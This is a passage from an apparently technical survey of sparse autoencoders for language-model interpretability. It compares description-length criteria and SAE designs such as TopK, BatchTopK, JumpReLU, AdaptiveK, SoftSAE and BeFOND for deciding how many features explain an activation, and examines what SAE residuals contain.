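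These examples treat features as either on or off, but real features also have strengths. At 7 bits per strength, the dictionary with the lower L0 has the shorter code in every case above. When A and B are independent, for example, the split dictionary takes 2.28 bits and the other takes 2.34, and splitting gives the shorter code whenever a strength takes more than about 1.6 bits. But a combined feature can only represent A and B in a fixed ratio, so it would rebuild the activation less accurately when their strengths vary. Whether description length discourages splitting in a real SAE depends on how these effects balance, which the toy model can't show.

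### Precision, tolerance and frequency

Description length looks more objective than a hand-picked k, but the analyst still has to make several choices.

The precision B matters less than one might expect. With the corrected naming cost, the 20-feature row of the Gemma-2-2B averages gives the shortest description for any B above about 5.6 bits, and the 38-feature row does for B between about 0.4 and 5.6 bits. Rounding more coarsely reduces the bits each feature takes but increases the reconstruction error, so B can't be arbitrarily small. Ramírez and Sapiro found no practical benefit from steps finer than 16 when coding image patches whose pixels range from 0 to 255.

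The tolerance on the loss matters far more. In the TopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B from the previous section, going from 80 to 640 features removed about three quarters of the remaining increase in prediction loss. At 21 bits per feature, it also lengthened the explanation from 1,680 to 13,440 bits. A stricter tolerance can therefore make the explanation eight times as long, and the MDL principle doesn't determine which tolerance is right.

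Fel and colleagues set the tolerance according to a task. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely until a simple classifier or predictor trained on them began to do worse. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped when rounding removed up to about 20% of the variance, but for depth estimation the limit was about 10%. This seems like a sensible way to choose a tolerance when the task is known, but an auditor looking for an unexpected concept doesn't have such a task.

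Even with a fixed tolerance, two codes of the same length can preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, all with 16,384 features and a target L0 of 32. One SAE in each pair minimised the usual reconstruction error. The other also had to preserve the predictions of linear probes, which are simple predictors fitted to the activations. Within each pair, L0 and the reconstruction error were almost identical, so the description lengths would be too, and counting bits gives no reason to prefer either SAE. But the second SAE distorted the probes' predictions by 10.6 to 11.4% less, though it did worse on the "Mary and John" task that Wang and colleagues studied.

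The formulas also assume that all features are equally common, which they aren't. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many other features are active only rarely. If the receiver has each feature's frequency, including a feature with frequency f adds log₂((1 − f)/f) bits to the description. This is 3.2 bits for a feature active on 10% of tokens and 16.6 bits for one active on 1 token in 100,000. With 7 more bits for the strength, the common feature has to remove about 0.6% of the squared residual in Gemma-2-2B, and the rare one 1.4%.

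Requiring more evidence for rare features makes sense statistically, because a rare feature is less likely to be present in any given activation. But this requirement is a bad fit for some safety work. A feature for planning a deception might be rare, and missing it could be much worse than missing a feature for punctuation. An auditor might reasonably keep using 14 bits for every feature, or use fewer bits for the features of concern, but the result would no longer be the shortest code.

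Frequencies could at least break ties. In the four-feature example, the correct pair, d₁ and d₂, left the same residual as the wrong pair, d₁ and d₃, so a code that uses the same number of bits for every feature gives both explanations the same length. A code based on frequencies would favour the correct pair if d₂ is more common than d₃, and the wrong pair if d₃ is more common.

### Coding several directions as one block

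The DINOv3 study by Fel and colleagues is the most thorough recent use of description length on a model's activations. They wanted to know whether concepts are better described by single directions or by blocks of several directions that switch on together. Adding directions always improved reconstruction, so they couldn't answer this from reconstruction alone.

Their description length has four parts: the names of the active blocks, the coordinates within each block, the residual and a share of the dictionary. For the residual, they measure how much variance remains in each independent direction and count only the part above the tolerance. Unlike the simple formula used for Gemma-2-2B above, this avoids treating correlated coordinates as separate evidence.

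Naming active directions in blocks takes fewer bits than naming them one by one. If a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks are active, naming those blocks takes about 164 bits. An ordinary SAE with the same 24,576 directions would need about 497 bits to name 48 active ones.

Fel and colleagues trained 96 versions of each of three block designs, at several widths and sparsities. In the design whose directions are at right angles within each block, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and they beat single directions at every width and sparsity. The evidence from a second design was weaker, because its best block size ranged from one to three, and a block of one is an ordinary SAE feature. Description length also changed little near the best block sizes. Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any exact block size.

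If this carries over to language models, some of the disagreement about k is about whether to count directions or concepts. An explanation with 48 directions might contain only 16 concepts, each with three coordinates. However, there doesn't seem to be a comparable published bit count for language-model SAEs, and concepts in a vision model may have more spatial structure than those in text.

### Short codes that mix concepts

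MDL-SAEs are motivated by the hope that concise explanations are also easier to understand. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, where they show that a short, accurate explanation can require features that mix several concepts. They measure length by L0 rather than in bits.

An SAE with room for only two features might have to represent three concepts, i, j and k. It could have one feature for j and one for k, or it could replace the feature for j with one that stands for i and j together. In a toy model where concepts are on or off, their directions are at right angles, and both features may be active at once, the mixed feature gives a lower reconstruction error whenever j occurs with i more often than without it. Training then favours the mixed feature, even though a reader would probably prefer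 the pure one. Keeping features pure must increase either the number of active features or the error.

Counting bits could reduce this conflict, because doubling the number of features adds only one bit to each name, so an SAE could often use separate features for i and j. It would still need two active features where one mixed feature would do. At 21 bits per active feature, this adds substantially to the description length if the concepts nearly always occur together. The feature-splitting calculation supports the same conclusion.

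Other measures of length would give different answers. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats a feature's average strength as the amount of information needed to encode it. By that measure, two features of strength 5 take as much information as one of strength 10, whereas the code used here needs 42 bits for the pair and 21 for the single feature.

Mencattini and colleagues also checked their theory against published scores for SAEs trained on Gemma. The theory predicts that if one SAE has both a lower L0 and a lower error than another, its features should be more mixed. But in 89% of such pairs of TopK SAEs, that SAE got the higher score from AutoInterp, which uses a language model to judge how well features can be labelled. They take this as evidence against the metric. However, their theorem concerns the best possible SAE within each budget, and trained SAEs may fall well short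 of that, so the result could also mean that the theory doesn't describe these SAEs well.

Description length also doesn't measure how hard each label is to read. Naming a feature takes 14 bits whether its label is "Paris" or "the second item in a list of legal exceptions". Under the simple formula, two 20-feature explanations have the same description length even if one has clear labels and the other has unusable ones, so only tests with readers can show which is more legible.

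## How sparse autoencoders set the number for each input

The rules above require an analyst to search a finished dictionary and compute a score. Most people instead use whatever k the SAE's encoder produces, since it already selects features for each activation.

A feature's score is its entry in W_enc (x − b) + b_enc, before σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Most designs score all the features in one pass against the original activation, without computing a residual between features. These designs differ mainly in which scores they keep.

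### The L1 penalty

Early SAEs for language models keep every positive score and set the negative ones to zero, an operation called ReLU. Training limits the number of features by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j.

The sum of the strengths is the L1 norm, and the designer chooses λ. This is the same trade-off as in the lasso, except that training produces one encoder for all activations instead of solving the problem separately for each one.

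Suppose a feature of length 1 is at right angles to the others and has true strength s. The loss is then lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. So λ/2 acts as a cutoff, but it is also subtracted from the strength of every feature above the cutoff, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 10 is recorded as 9 and one of strength 1.5 as 0.5.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe a related dilemma in *Jumping Ahead*. When a feature is absent, its score is usually low but not always negative, so ReLU lets some false positives through. Lowering the feature's entry in b_enc removes them but also reduces the feature's strength when it is present.

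Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or k, by halving all the strengths and doubling the length of every direction. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1, or by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Even then, the penalty depends on total strength rather than the number of features, so one feature of strength 10 adds as much to it as ten of strength 1. Designers have to try different values of λ to find one that gives the desired L0.

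### TopK

The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The designer chooses k directly. The main training loss is the squared error, with no penalty that pushes the strengths towards zero.

The number of active features can still fall below k if fewer than k scores are positive. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a TopK SAE with k = 640 on the small model Pythia-160M used only 461 features on one of six texts. Gao and colleagues found that this rarely matters at reasonable values of k.

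The more serious problem is that k is the same for every input. To be selected, a feature must score higher than the (k+1)th feature. That threshold can be very low when an activation contains little and high when it contains a lot, so we can't tell how strong a feature is from its being selected.

The reconstruction error gives no natural value for k either. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error of SAEs on GPT-4 from k and the dictionary size n. With 16 million features, the predicted share of variance left unexplained is about 30% for k = 32 and 23% for k = 128. As the dictionary grows without limit, that share approaches about 0.27 × k^(−0.085), or 20% for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128. The formula holds only when k is small compared with n.

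### BatchTopK and a single threshold

For a batch of N activations and a target of k features per activation, BatchTopK keeps the N × k highest scores across the whole batch, so some activations get more than k features and others fewer.

In this example, the features of two activations, A and B, are all at right angles to each other, and each feature's score equals its true strength. A has scores of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and B has scores of 4, 2 and 1. The target is three features per activation.

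| Design | Kept for A | Kept for B | Squared error, A | Squared error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 9, 8, 7 | 4, 2, 1 | 62 | 0 |
| BatchTopK | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The shared budget reduces the total error from 62 to 6. But it leaves 24% of B's squared length unexplained, whereas TopK reconstructed B perfectly. BatchTopK gives more features to long activations because they contribute most to the total error.

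After training, an explanation shouldn't depend on which other activations are in the batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replace the budget with a fixed threshold. They take the smallest feature strength kept in each batch and average it over many batches. If the threshold were 4, as in this example, an activation with twenty features of strength 3.9 would get an empty explanation.

The counts of 1 to over 80 mentioned earlier came from an SAE with an L0 of 32, and very low counts clustered on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. A fixed k of 32 clearly wastes features on that token, but this easy case doesn't show whether 80 was the right number for the activations with the highest counts. Stępień and colleagues call the variation "largely incidental", since several high scores may reflect redundant features or noise.

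The threshold also keeps the average only close to its target. In their tests, a BatchTopK SAE with a target of 180 used an average of 196 features for image activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Another, with a target of 320, averaged 302 on Gemma-2-2B.

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. The advantage seems modest. In the SoftSAE comparison, BatchTopK explained the same variance as TopK with about 4 to 6% fewer features at targets of 40, 80 and 160.

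Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, isolated the effect of letting the number of active features vary between tokens. They compared using exactly 64 features per token with using one threshold that gave 64 on average, in SAEs trained with 64 active features on Gemma-2-2B. Switching to the threshold raised the share of variance explained by only 0.0013 for BatchTopK and lowered it from 0.8577 to 0.8511 for TopK.

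Varying k hardly improves the average reconstruction. The better reason to vary it is that individual explanations might contain fewer irrelevant features or omit fewer real ones, which the average reconstruction doesn't measure.

### JumpReLU and the price of a feature

A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold θ_j for each feature. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage, and a score below it becomes zero. The training loss is

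‖x − x̂‖² + λk.

Here each feature adds the same penalty, λ, whether it is strong or weak, much like the penalty in an information criterion.

To see how the price determines the thresholds, let r be the residual without a given feature. Adding that feature, with length 1 and strength z, reduces the squared error by

2z(d · r) − z².

Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how the expected loss changes as the threshold of feature j rises:

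rate of change = (average saving at the threshold − λ) × p_j(θ_j).

The average saving is the mean reduction in squared error over activations where the feature's score is exactly θ_j, and p_j(θ_j) measures how common such scores are. If the average saving is greater than λ, raising the threshold would increase the loss, so training lowers it. If the saving is less than λ, training raises the threshold. The threshold settles where the two are equal.

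When a feature is at right angles to the others and the encoder scores it correctly, z equals d · r and including the feature reduces the squared error by z², so the threshold is √λ. An information criterion with known noise and a penalty of c per feature uses a cutoff of σ√c, so the two cutoffs are equal when λ = cσ². Using the earlier estimate that σ² is 0.0042% of the variance for Gemma-2-2B, the risk inflation criterion corresponds to a λ of about 0.08% of the variance and BIC to about 0.03%. In practice, designers choose λ to get a convenient L0, without reference to noise.

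Thresholds differ between features because some scores are less accurate than others. Suppose overlapping features inflate a score to 3 when d · r is only 2. Including the feature then reduces the squared error by 2 × 3 × 2 − 3² = 3, whereas an accurate score of 3 would reduce it by 9. If each included feature adds a penalty of 4, an accurately scored feature has a threshold of 2, but this one isn't worth including even at a score of 3.

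A feature at its threshold reduces reconstruction error by λ only on average. It might reduce the error by 8 on one activation and by nothing on another, and the encoder treats both the same way. An analyst therefore can't assume that every selected feature reduced the error by at least λ on a given activation.

JumpReLU is also harder to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't turn any feature on or off, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this signal from scores within a narrow window around the threshold. The window must be wide enough to limit noise in the estimate but narrow enough to limit bias.

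Reaching a particular L0 again takes trial and error. To get 16, 32 and 64 active features, Bussmann and colleagues set the penalty λ to 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B, and to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small. Quadrupling the number of active features meant dividing λ by 20 on Gemma-2-2B and by 5 on GPT-2 small.

Both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have some features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and so appear in more than 10% of explanations. These features are often harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found fewer than 80 of them in JumpReLU SAEs with 131,072 features.

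Comparisons of accuracy are mixed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK at reconstructing activations of Gemma-2-9B. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations of Gemma-2-2B better than JumpReLU at every feature count tested. However, JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions at 32 and 64 features.

### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

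*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats feature selection as an allocation problem. For a batch of B tokens and a dictionary of F features, the aim is to choose the token-feature matches, at most M in total, that give the lowest reconstruction error.

Finding the best matches between tokens and features would be hard to do exactly, so Ayonrinde assumes that the highest scores contribute most to the reconstruction. TopK then matches each token with its k highest-scoring features. Mutual Choice takes the M highest scores in the batch, with no limit on the number of matches per token or feature, so it is essentially the same as BatchTopK. Ayonrinde developed the idea at about the same time as Bussmann's team.

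The assumption fails when features overlap. In the earlier four-feature example, any design that ranks features by their inner products with the activation would choose the false feature d₃ first.

Feature Choice instead makes each feature active on the m tokens in a batch where its score is highest. Because every feature is active in every batch, none goes permanently unused. Unused features are a problem in large SAEs. Ayonrinde cites one with 34 million features, of which nearly 65% were inactive.

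Features aren't all equally common, so the quotas vary with a feature's rank i in the frequency order:

m_i ∝ 1 / (i + β)^α.

For GPT-2 small, α is about 1 and β about 6.8. SAEs trained with Mutual Choice preserved the model's predictions better than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, whether or not they were then fine-tuned with Feature Choice.

Quotas cause false positives for rare concepts. Ayonrinde trained on batches of 1,536 tokens, and every feature had to be active on at least one token in each batch. If a concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, its feature has to be active about 65 times as often as the concept occurs. Nearly all of those activations would be false positives.

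Feature Choice's quotas do have a useful statistical interpretation, since a feature with a quota of 12 in 1,536 is active only when its score is in the top 0.8% of its own scores. This resembles the earlier proposal to compare a feature's match with its matches on unrelated tokens. But Feature Choice doesn't correct for testing thousands of features on each token, and it works only on a batch. To explain one activation, an analyst would probably have to convert each quota into a threshold, which would make the method much like JumpReLU.

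A threshold can also come from an activation's own scores. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract a threshold τ from every score and set negative results to zero. They choose τ so that the remaining values add up to 1. Scores of 3, 2.8, 2.6 and 1 give τ ≈ 2.47 and three features, while scores of 3, 1 and 0.5 give τ = 2 and one feature.

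This operation, sparsemax, needs no k or λ. But every selected feature's score must be within 1 of the highest, so a single dominant feature can exclude all the others. The paper reports much lower reconstruction error for sparsemax than for TopK on GPT-2 small. However, TopK's error there jumps between 0.010 and 0.059 as the dictionary size changes, which suggests that some of the baselines trained badly.

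### Predicting k with AdaptiveK and SoftSAE

AdaptiveK, the design by Yao and colleagues, predicts how complex a text is and sets k accordingly. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax, density of concepts and specialisation. They then fitted a linear probe, c = w · x + b, to predict the rating from the activation at the text's last token. A steepness s controls how the prediction becomes a number of features:

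k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + exp(−s((c − c_min)/(c_max − c_min) − 0.5))).

In the experiments, k_min was 20 and k_max was 320. The SAE keeps the k highest scores, as in TopK. Training starts with the probe alone, moves to the SAE with the probe fixed, and ends with both together. A penalty in the last stage keeps the probe close to its original weights, so that training for reconstruction doesn't worsen its complexity predictions.

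The probe predicts the ratings reasonably well, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 and typical errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points in the four models plotted in the paper. On Pythia-70M, two nonlinear predictors did about as well as the linear one.

In an example from Pythia-160M, the two simplest texts got 91 and 103 features, two of moderate complexity got 159 and 194, and the two most complex got 269 and 294. The number of features rises by roughly 19 per point of complexity, so a typical error by the probe changes it by about 20 to 27.

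Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other designs at the same sparsity, on eight models. They trained on only 250,000 activations, one from each text, while a standard benchmark for SAEs uses 500 million tokens. The advantage might not hold with more training data or on activations from the middle of a text.

SoftSAE doesn't use complexity ratings. A small neural network takes the activation x and predicts

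k̂ = σ(MLP(x)) · k_max,

where MLP(x) is the network's output and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Stępień and colleagues set k_max to twice the target average. The network has one hidden layer, as wide as the dictionary, and its first-layer weights start as a copy of the encoder's.

With ordinary top-k selection, training can't adjust the network that predicts k̂, because a tiny change in k̂ usually doesn't change which features the SAE keeps. SoftSAE therefore uses a differentiable top-k during training. It gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂, and multiplies each feature's strength by its weight. The reconstruction error then changes smoothly with k̂, so training can adjust the network.

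Without a budget, the network would always ask for more features. The loss therefore includes the penalty

(1/β) ln(1 + exp(β(average k̂ − k))),

where k is the target. With β = 5, the setting they used, the penalty is 0.001 when the average is one feature below the target, 0.14 at the target and 1.001 when it is one feature above. An individual activation can still use far more than k if others use less.

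The smooth weights also create a loophole, because features with tiny but non-zero weights can carry information that doesn't count towards the budget. To close it, Stępień and colleagues freeze the network for the last part of training and switch to ordinary top-k selection, with k̂ rounded to a whole number.

The table gives the share of variance that three designs explained on Gemma-2-2B, with the actual L0 in brackets.

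| Target k | SoftSAE | BatchTopK | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.821 (18.0) | 0.831 (19.5) | 0.828 (20) |
| 40 | 0.846 (36.7) | 0.857 (38.3) | 0.857 (40) |
| 80 | 0.874 (74.4) | 0.882 (75.6) | 0.882 (80) |
| 160 | 0.891 (152.7) | 0.904 (150.6) | 0.904 (160) |
| 320 | 0.920 (302.4) | 0.928 (302.3) | 0.927 (320) |

SoftSAE explains about as much variance as the other designs, or slightly less. At the lower targets, part of the gap is due to SoftSAE using fewer features, but at a target of 160 it uses more features than BatchTopK and still explains less. On CLIP's image activations, the three designs were within about one percentage point of one another. SoftSAE also took about 6 hours to train on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 2.5 hours for the others. Stępień and colleagues argue that its advantage is better-separated features.

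Predicting k for each input may not improve reconstruction much. If features are at right angles and their scores are accurate, BatchTopK already gives the lowest possible total error for a given average k by keeping the highest scores in the whole batch. A predictor can improve on this only by correcting for overlaps between features or inaccurate scores.

### Whether perceived complexity is the right quantity

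AdaptiveK assumes that texts that seem complex need more features. SoftSAE provides some independent support, because its network learns from reconstruction error, without complexity ratings. The network gave low values of k̂ to images of one object on a plain background, and high values to images with several objects or written text. But these examples came from the extremes, so they don't show how closely k̂ follows complexity in between.

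The number of features an activation needs also depends on the dictionary. A dictionary with a feature for "meningitis symptoms" might cover a technical passage with a few features, while an everyday scene with no feature of its own might take many. Stępień and colleagues found many birds among the images with the lowest k̂, and they suggest that CLIP represents the concept of a bird very distinctly. Another possible explanation is that the dictionary has good features for birds.

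Simplifying complex images lowered k̂, but covering parts of an image with black rectangles lowered it less than blurring, careful cropping or filling the gap with matching background. The network seems to treat the sharp edges of a rectangle as extra content. That may well be correct if CLIP also represents those edges, but then k̂ doesn't measure how much meaning a person sees in the image.

AdaptiveK also has a mismatch in scope, because GPT-4.1-mini rates a text of about a thousand tokens while the SAE explains the activation at one position. The last token of a difficult legal argument might be a full stop, and it isn't obvious how much information about the argument the activation there contains.

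Stępień and colleagues offer a more theoretical justification, based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data can vary around a given point. This isn't the same as the number of features either. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the local intrinsic dimension is one, but describing a position on the circle takes at least two directions.

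A better test would run one of the earlier stopping rules on each activation and measure how well rated complexity predicts the resulting k. Until someone shows that it predicts k well, complexity seems a poor basis for deciding how many features an auditor sees. A short, plain request could cause unusual computation in the model, and AdaptiveK would probably give that request one of the shortest explanations.

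### Choosing k after training

The designs so far give the analyst one k for each activation. In an ordinary TopK SAE, changing k afterwards can make the reconstruction much worse, as the four-feature example shows. Suppose the encoder uses the inner products with x as strengths, which are 7 for d₃ and 5 each for d₁ and d₂. With k = 1, the reconstruction is 7d₃ and the residual has length 1.12. Adding 5d₁ increases this length to 4.27, and adding 5d₂ as well increases it to 7.02, almost the length of the activation.

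The features overlap in the parts of x they explain, so their sum overshoots. A trained encoder learns smaller strengths that work together at the k used in training, but these strengths are wrong for other values of k. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found this pattern in vision models, where TopK SAEs could get worse as k moved away from its training value. ReLU SAEs levelled off instead, because they had no more features with positive scores to add.

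HierarchicalTopK, the design that Balagansky and colleagues propose, trains one SAE for many values of k at once. Let x̂_j be the reconstruction from the j highest scores. The loss is the average error over all budgets up to a maximum K:

(1/K) Σ ‖x − x̂_j‖², summed over j from 1 to K.

The highest-scoring feature contributes to all K reconstructions, while the lowest-scoring one contributes only to the last. With K = 128, a bad first feature therefore affects 128 terms of the loss, and a bad 128th feature affects only one. This encourages the SAE to put the most useful features first.

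On Gemma-2-2B, one HierarchicalTopK SAE with a dictionary of 65,536 features matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately to use 32, 64 and 128 features per input. Computing the loss at only every eighth feature count worked just as well as computing it at every count, but using only every 64th made reconstruction clearly worse below 128 features.

Balagansky and colleagues also tested shortening the explanations of SAEs trained to use 128 features per input. In TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, many more features became almost inactive, appearing on fewer than one token in 100,000. HierarchicalTopK kept more features in use. Its features also got nearly the same automated interpretability score at 128 as at 32, whereas the other designs scored lower when trained with 128.

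This makes it safer to choose k later, but the training doesn't show which k to choose. A low average error also doesn't guarantee that adding a feature improves every reconstruction. The evidence comes from one language model, and Balagansky and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to check the interpretability results.

MP-SAE does guarantee that the error never rises as k increases, because its encoder is matching pursuit. The designer fixes the number of steps for training, but an analyst can later take fewer or more. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests choosing a target level of reconstruction and adding features until the SAE reaches it. This is the residual-norm rule, which has the problems described earlier if the target is a percentage.

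The guarantee covers only the error, so MP-SAE would still start with the false feature d₃ in the four-feature example. The version in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* also picks the feature with the largest inner product, not the largest absolute value, which favours positive strengths. In the example, it would select d₃, d₁ and then d₄, which is pure noise. It would then stall with a residual of length 0.6, because removing the rest requires a negative strength for d₂.

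On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs did with the same number of features. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of such step-by-step methods on language models as mixed. MP-SAE is also slower, because it compares a new residual with the dictionary for every feature it adds.

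### Re-solving with a fixed dictionary

An analyst can also set aside a trained SAE's encoder and solve for the features and strengths using only its dictionary, which is called inference-time optimisation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this with gradient pursuit, a variant of OMP that needs less compute. It only approximates the refit after each pick, using operations that run efficiently on AI chips. The analyst can then try many values of k on one dictionary without retraining, and use any of the stopping rules from the earlier sections.

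*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses matching pursuit instead of a trained encoder. Its dictionary consists of stored activations from the model, and matching pursuit expresses each new activation as a sum of at most k of them, where k is set in advance.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a one-pass encoder as giving up some precision for speed, which is the reason to expect an improvement. Vafaii and colleagues prove a limit on what such an encoder can do when activations are made of features that are either on or off, plus Gaussian noise. If feature i partly overlaps another feature, no function of a single weighted sum of the coordinates can give, for every activation, the correct probability that i is present.

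They explain this with the example of wet grass, which either rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain is more likely, so the sprinkler is less likely, even though the roof provides no direct evidence about the sprinkler. Similarly, evidence for one feature can count against an overlapping one, and a fixed weighted sum can't always account for this.

But better selection can't make up for a bad dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data where they knew the true features. They replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the lasso separately for each input. FISTA still fell short of recovering the true features when it used the SAE's dictionary, but it recovered them almost perfectly with the correct dictionary, even in combinations absent from the training data. Many of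 the SAE's directions were substantially wrong, so no stopping rule could have produced a correct list from them.

Vafaii and colleagues therefore change both parts. Their BeFOND has no encoder. It starts with a prior probability π that each feature is on, then repeatedly updates all the probabilities for the activation at hand. In its standard form, with noise variance σ² in every coordinate, their equations settle where

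log-odds of the feature = ln(π / (1 − π)) + (squared error saved) / (2σ²).

Here the saving is what the feature would add to the contributions of the other features, each weighted by its probability. A feature is more likely on than off when the second term exceeds ln((1 − π)/π). Apart from the unit, this threshold is the code length given in the description-length section for naming a feature that occurs with frequency π, so BeFOND has the same drawback for an auditor looking for a rare concept.

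On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND's individual features detected known concepts better than those of the SAEs it was compared with. With 524,000 features, BeFOND needed about 6 million training tokens to match published JumpReLU SAEs trained on 8 billion. These results are promising, but BeFOND changes both the dictionary and the selection rule, so they don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

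### The closest statistical rules

| Design | What decides k for an activation | Closest statistical rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Number of positive scores | The lasso | One pass only approximates the lasso solution |
| TopK | A preset number | Fixed k | Strengths aren't refitted when k changes |
| BatchTopK, Mutual Choice | One threshold for all features | Maximum correlation | The threshold comes from a budget, and the scores from the whole activation |
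| JumpReLU | A threshold for each feature | Information criterion with known σ, where λ = cσ² | The price holds only on average |
| Feature Choice | A quota of tokens for each feature | Comparison with unrelated tokens | No correction for testing many features |
| Sparsemax | Strengths that must add up to 1 | The lasso with a fixed total strength | The total is the same for every activation |
| AdaptiveK | Predicted complexity of the text | Fixed k | k varies with the prediction |
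| SoftSAE | A network trained on reconstruction error | Fixed k | k varies, with a penalty on its average in training |
| HierarchicalTopK | The analyst, up to a maximum K | Fixed k | One dictionary serves many values of k |
| MP-SAE | A number of steps or a target error | Matching pursuit with a fixed k or the residual-norm rule | The dictionary is trained for this search |
| Inference-time optimisation | Any stopping rule | OMP with that rule | Gradient pursuit refits only approximately |
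| BeFOND | The probability that each feature is on | Description length with feature frequencies | Features are on or off, with no separate strength |

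## What the unselected remainder contains

Most of the stopping rules, including several that don't need σ, treat whatever the chosen features leave out as noise. Researchers can test this assumption by collecting the residuals of many activations and looking for patterns in them.

### Residuals that depend on the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark did this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 (the 2B and 9B models) and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and kept the tokens after position 200, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear predictors to 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

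One predictor estimated the squared length of the residual as a · x plus a constant, where x is the activation, and explained between 70% and 95% of the variation, depending on the SAE. If the residual were Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the predictor would explain almost none of the variation, because the squared length of the noise has no linear relationship to the activation. In 2304 dimensions, that squared length would also vary by only about 3% from one draw to the next.

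But a sum of unlearned features would be easy to predict in this way. Suppose the residual consists of two features at right angles, y₁ and y₂, with strengths 3 and 4 when present. Its squared length is 9, 16 or 25, depending on which are present. If the other features are at right angles to these two, then with a = 3y₁ + 4y₂, a · x equals the squared length in every case. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that residuals consist largely of features the SAE hasn't learned.

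They also predicted the whole residual vector by multiplying the activation by a fitted matrix, which explained 15 to 72% of the residual's variance. This is weaker evidence against noise than it looks, because any noise is also part of the activation. In a direction where the features contribute nothing, the activation is all noise, and a linear map can recover that noise perfectly.

The matrix at least does more than correct shrinkage. The reconstructions were about 10% too short. If the matrix had only corrected for that, its predictions would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activations, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

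Engels and colleagues then split each residual into a linear part, which the matrix predicted, and a nonlinear part, which it didn't. For one SAE on Gemma-2-9B, with 16,000 features and an L0 of about 60, the two parts were about equal in size. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. The features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the linear part contains more unlearned features.

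The nonlinear part may come mostly from the SAE's own small errors in the directions and strengths of its features. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, a larger dictionary with the same L0 reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Selecting features better, by using gradient pursuit with the same number of features for each activation as the SAE's own encoder, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly affected the nonlinear part. A higher L0 did reduce the nonlinear part.

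SAEs trained on a narrower range of text give further evidence that residuals contain unlearned features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 from about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones, and their residuals were smaller and harder to predict linearly. However, the texts had a uniform format, which may have made their activations easier to reconstruct.

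One theory does treat the remainder as noise. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model a representation as a sparse sum of features plus an estimation error, which arises because the model saw limited data about each thing. They found that language models and text embedding models agreed more closely on common words than on rare ones, in a pattern consistent with an error proportional to 1/√f for a word of frequency f. This doesn't test what SAE residuals contain. Even if the theory is right, a word 100 times rarer than another would have ten times the σ, so one cutoff couldn't suit both words.

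### How much the residual affects predictions

Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors in GPT-2 small affect the model's output more than random noise of the same size, which suggests that the errors aren't just noise. Replacing a residual stream activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. He measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

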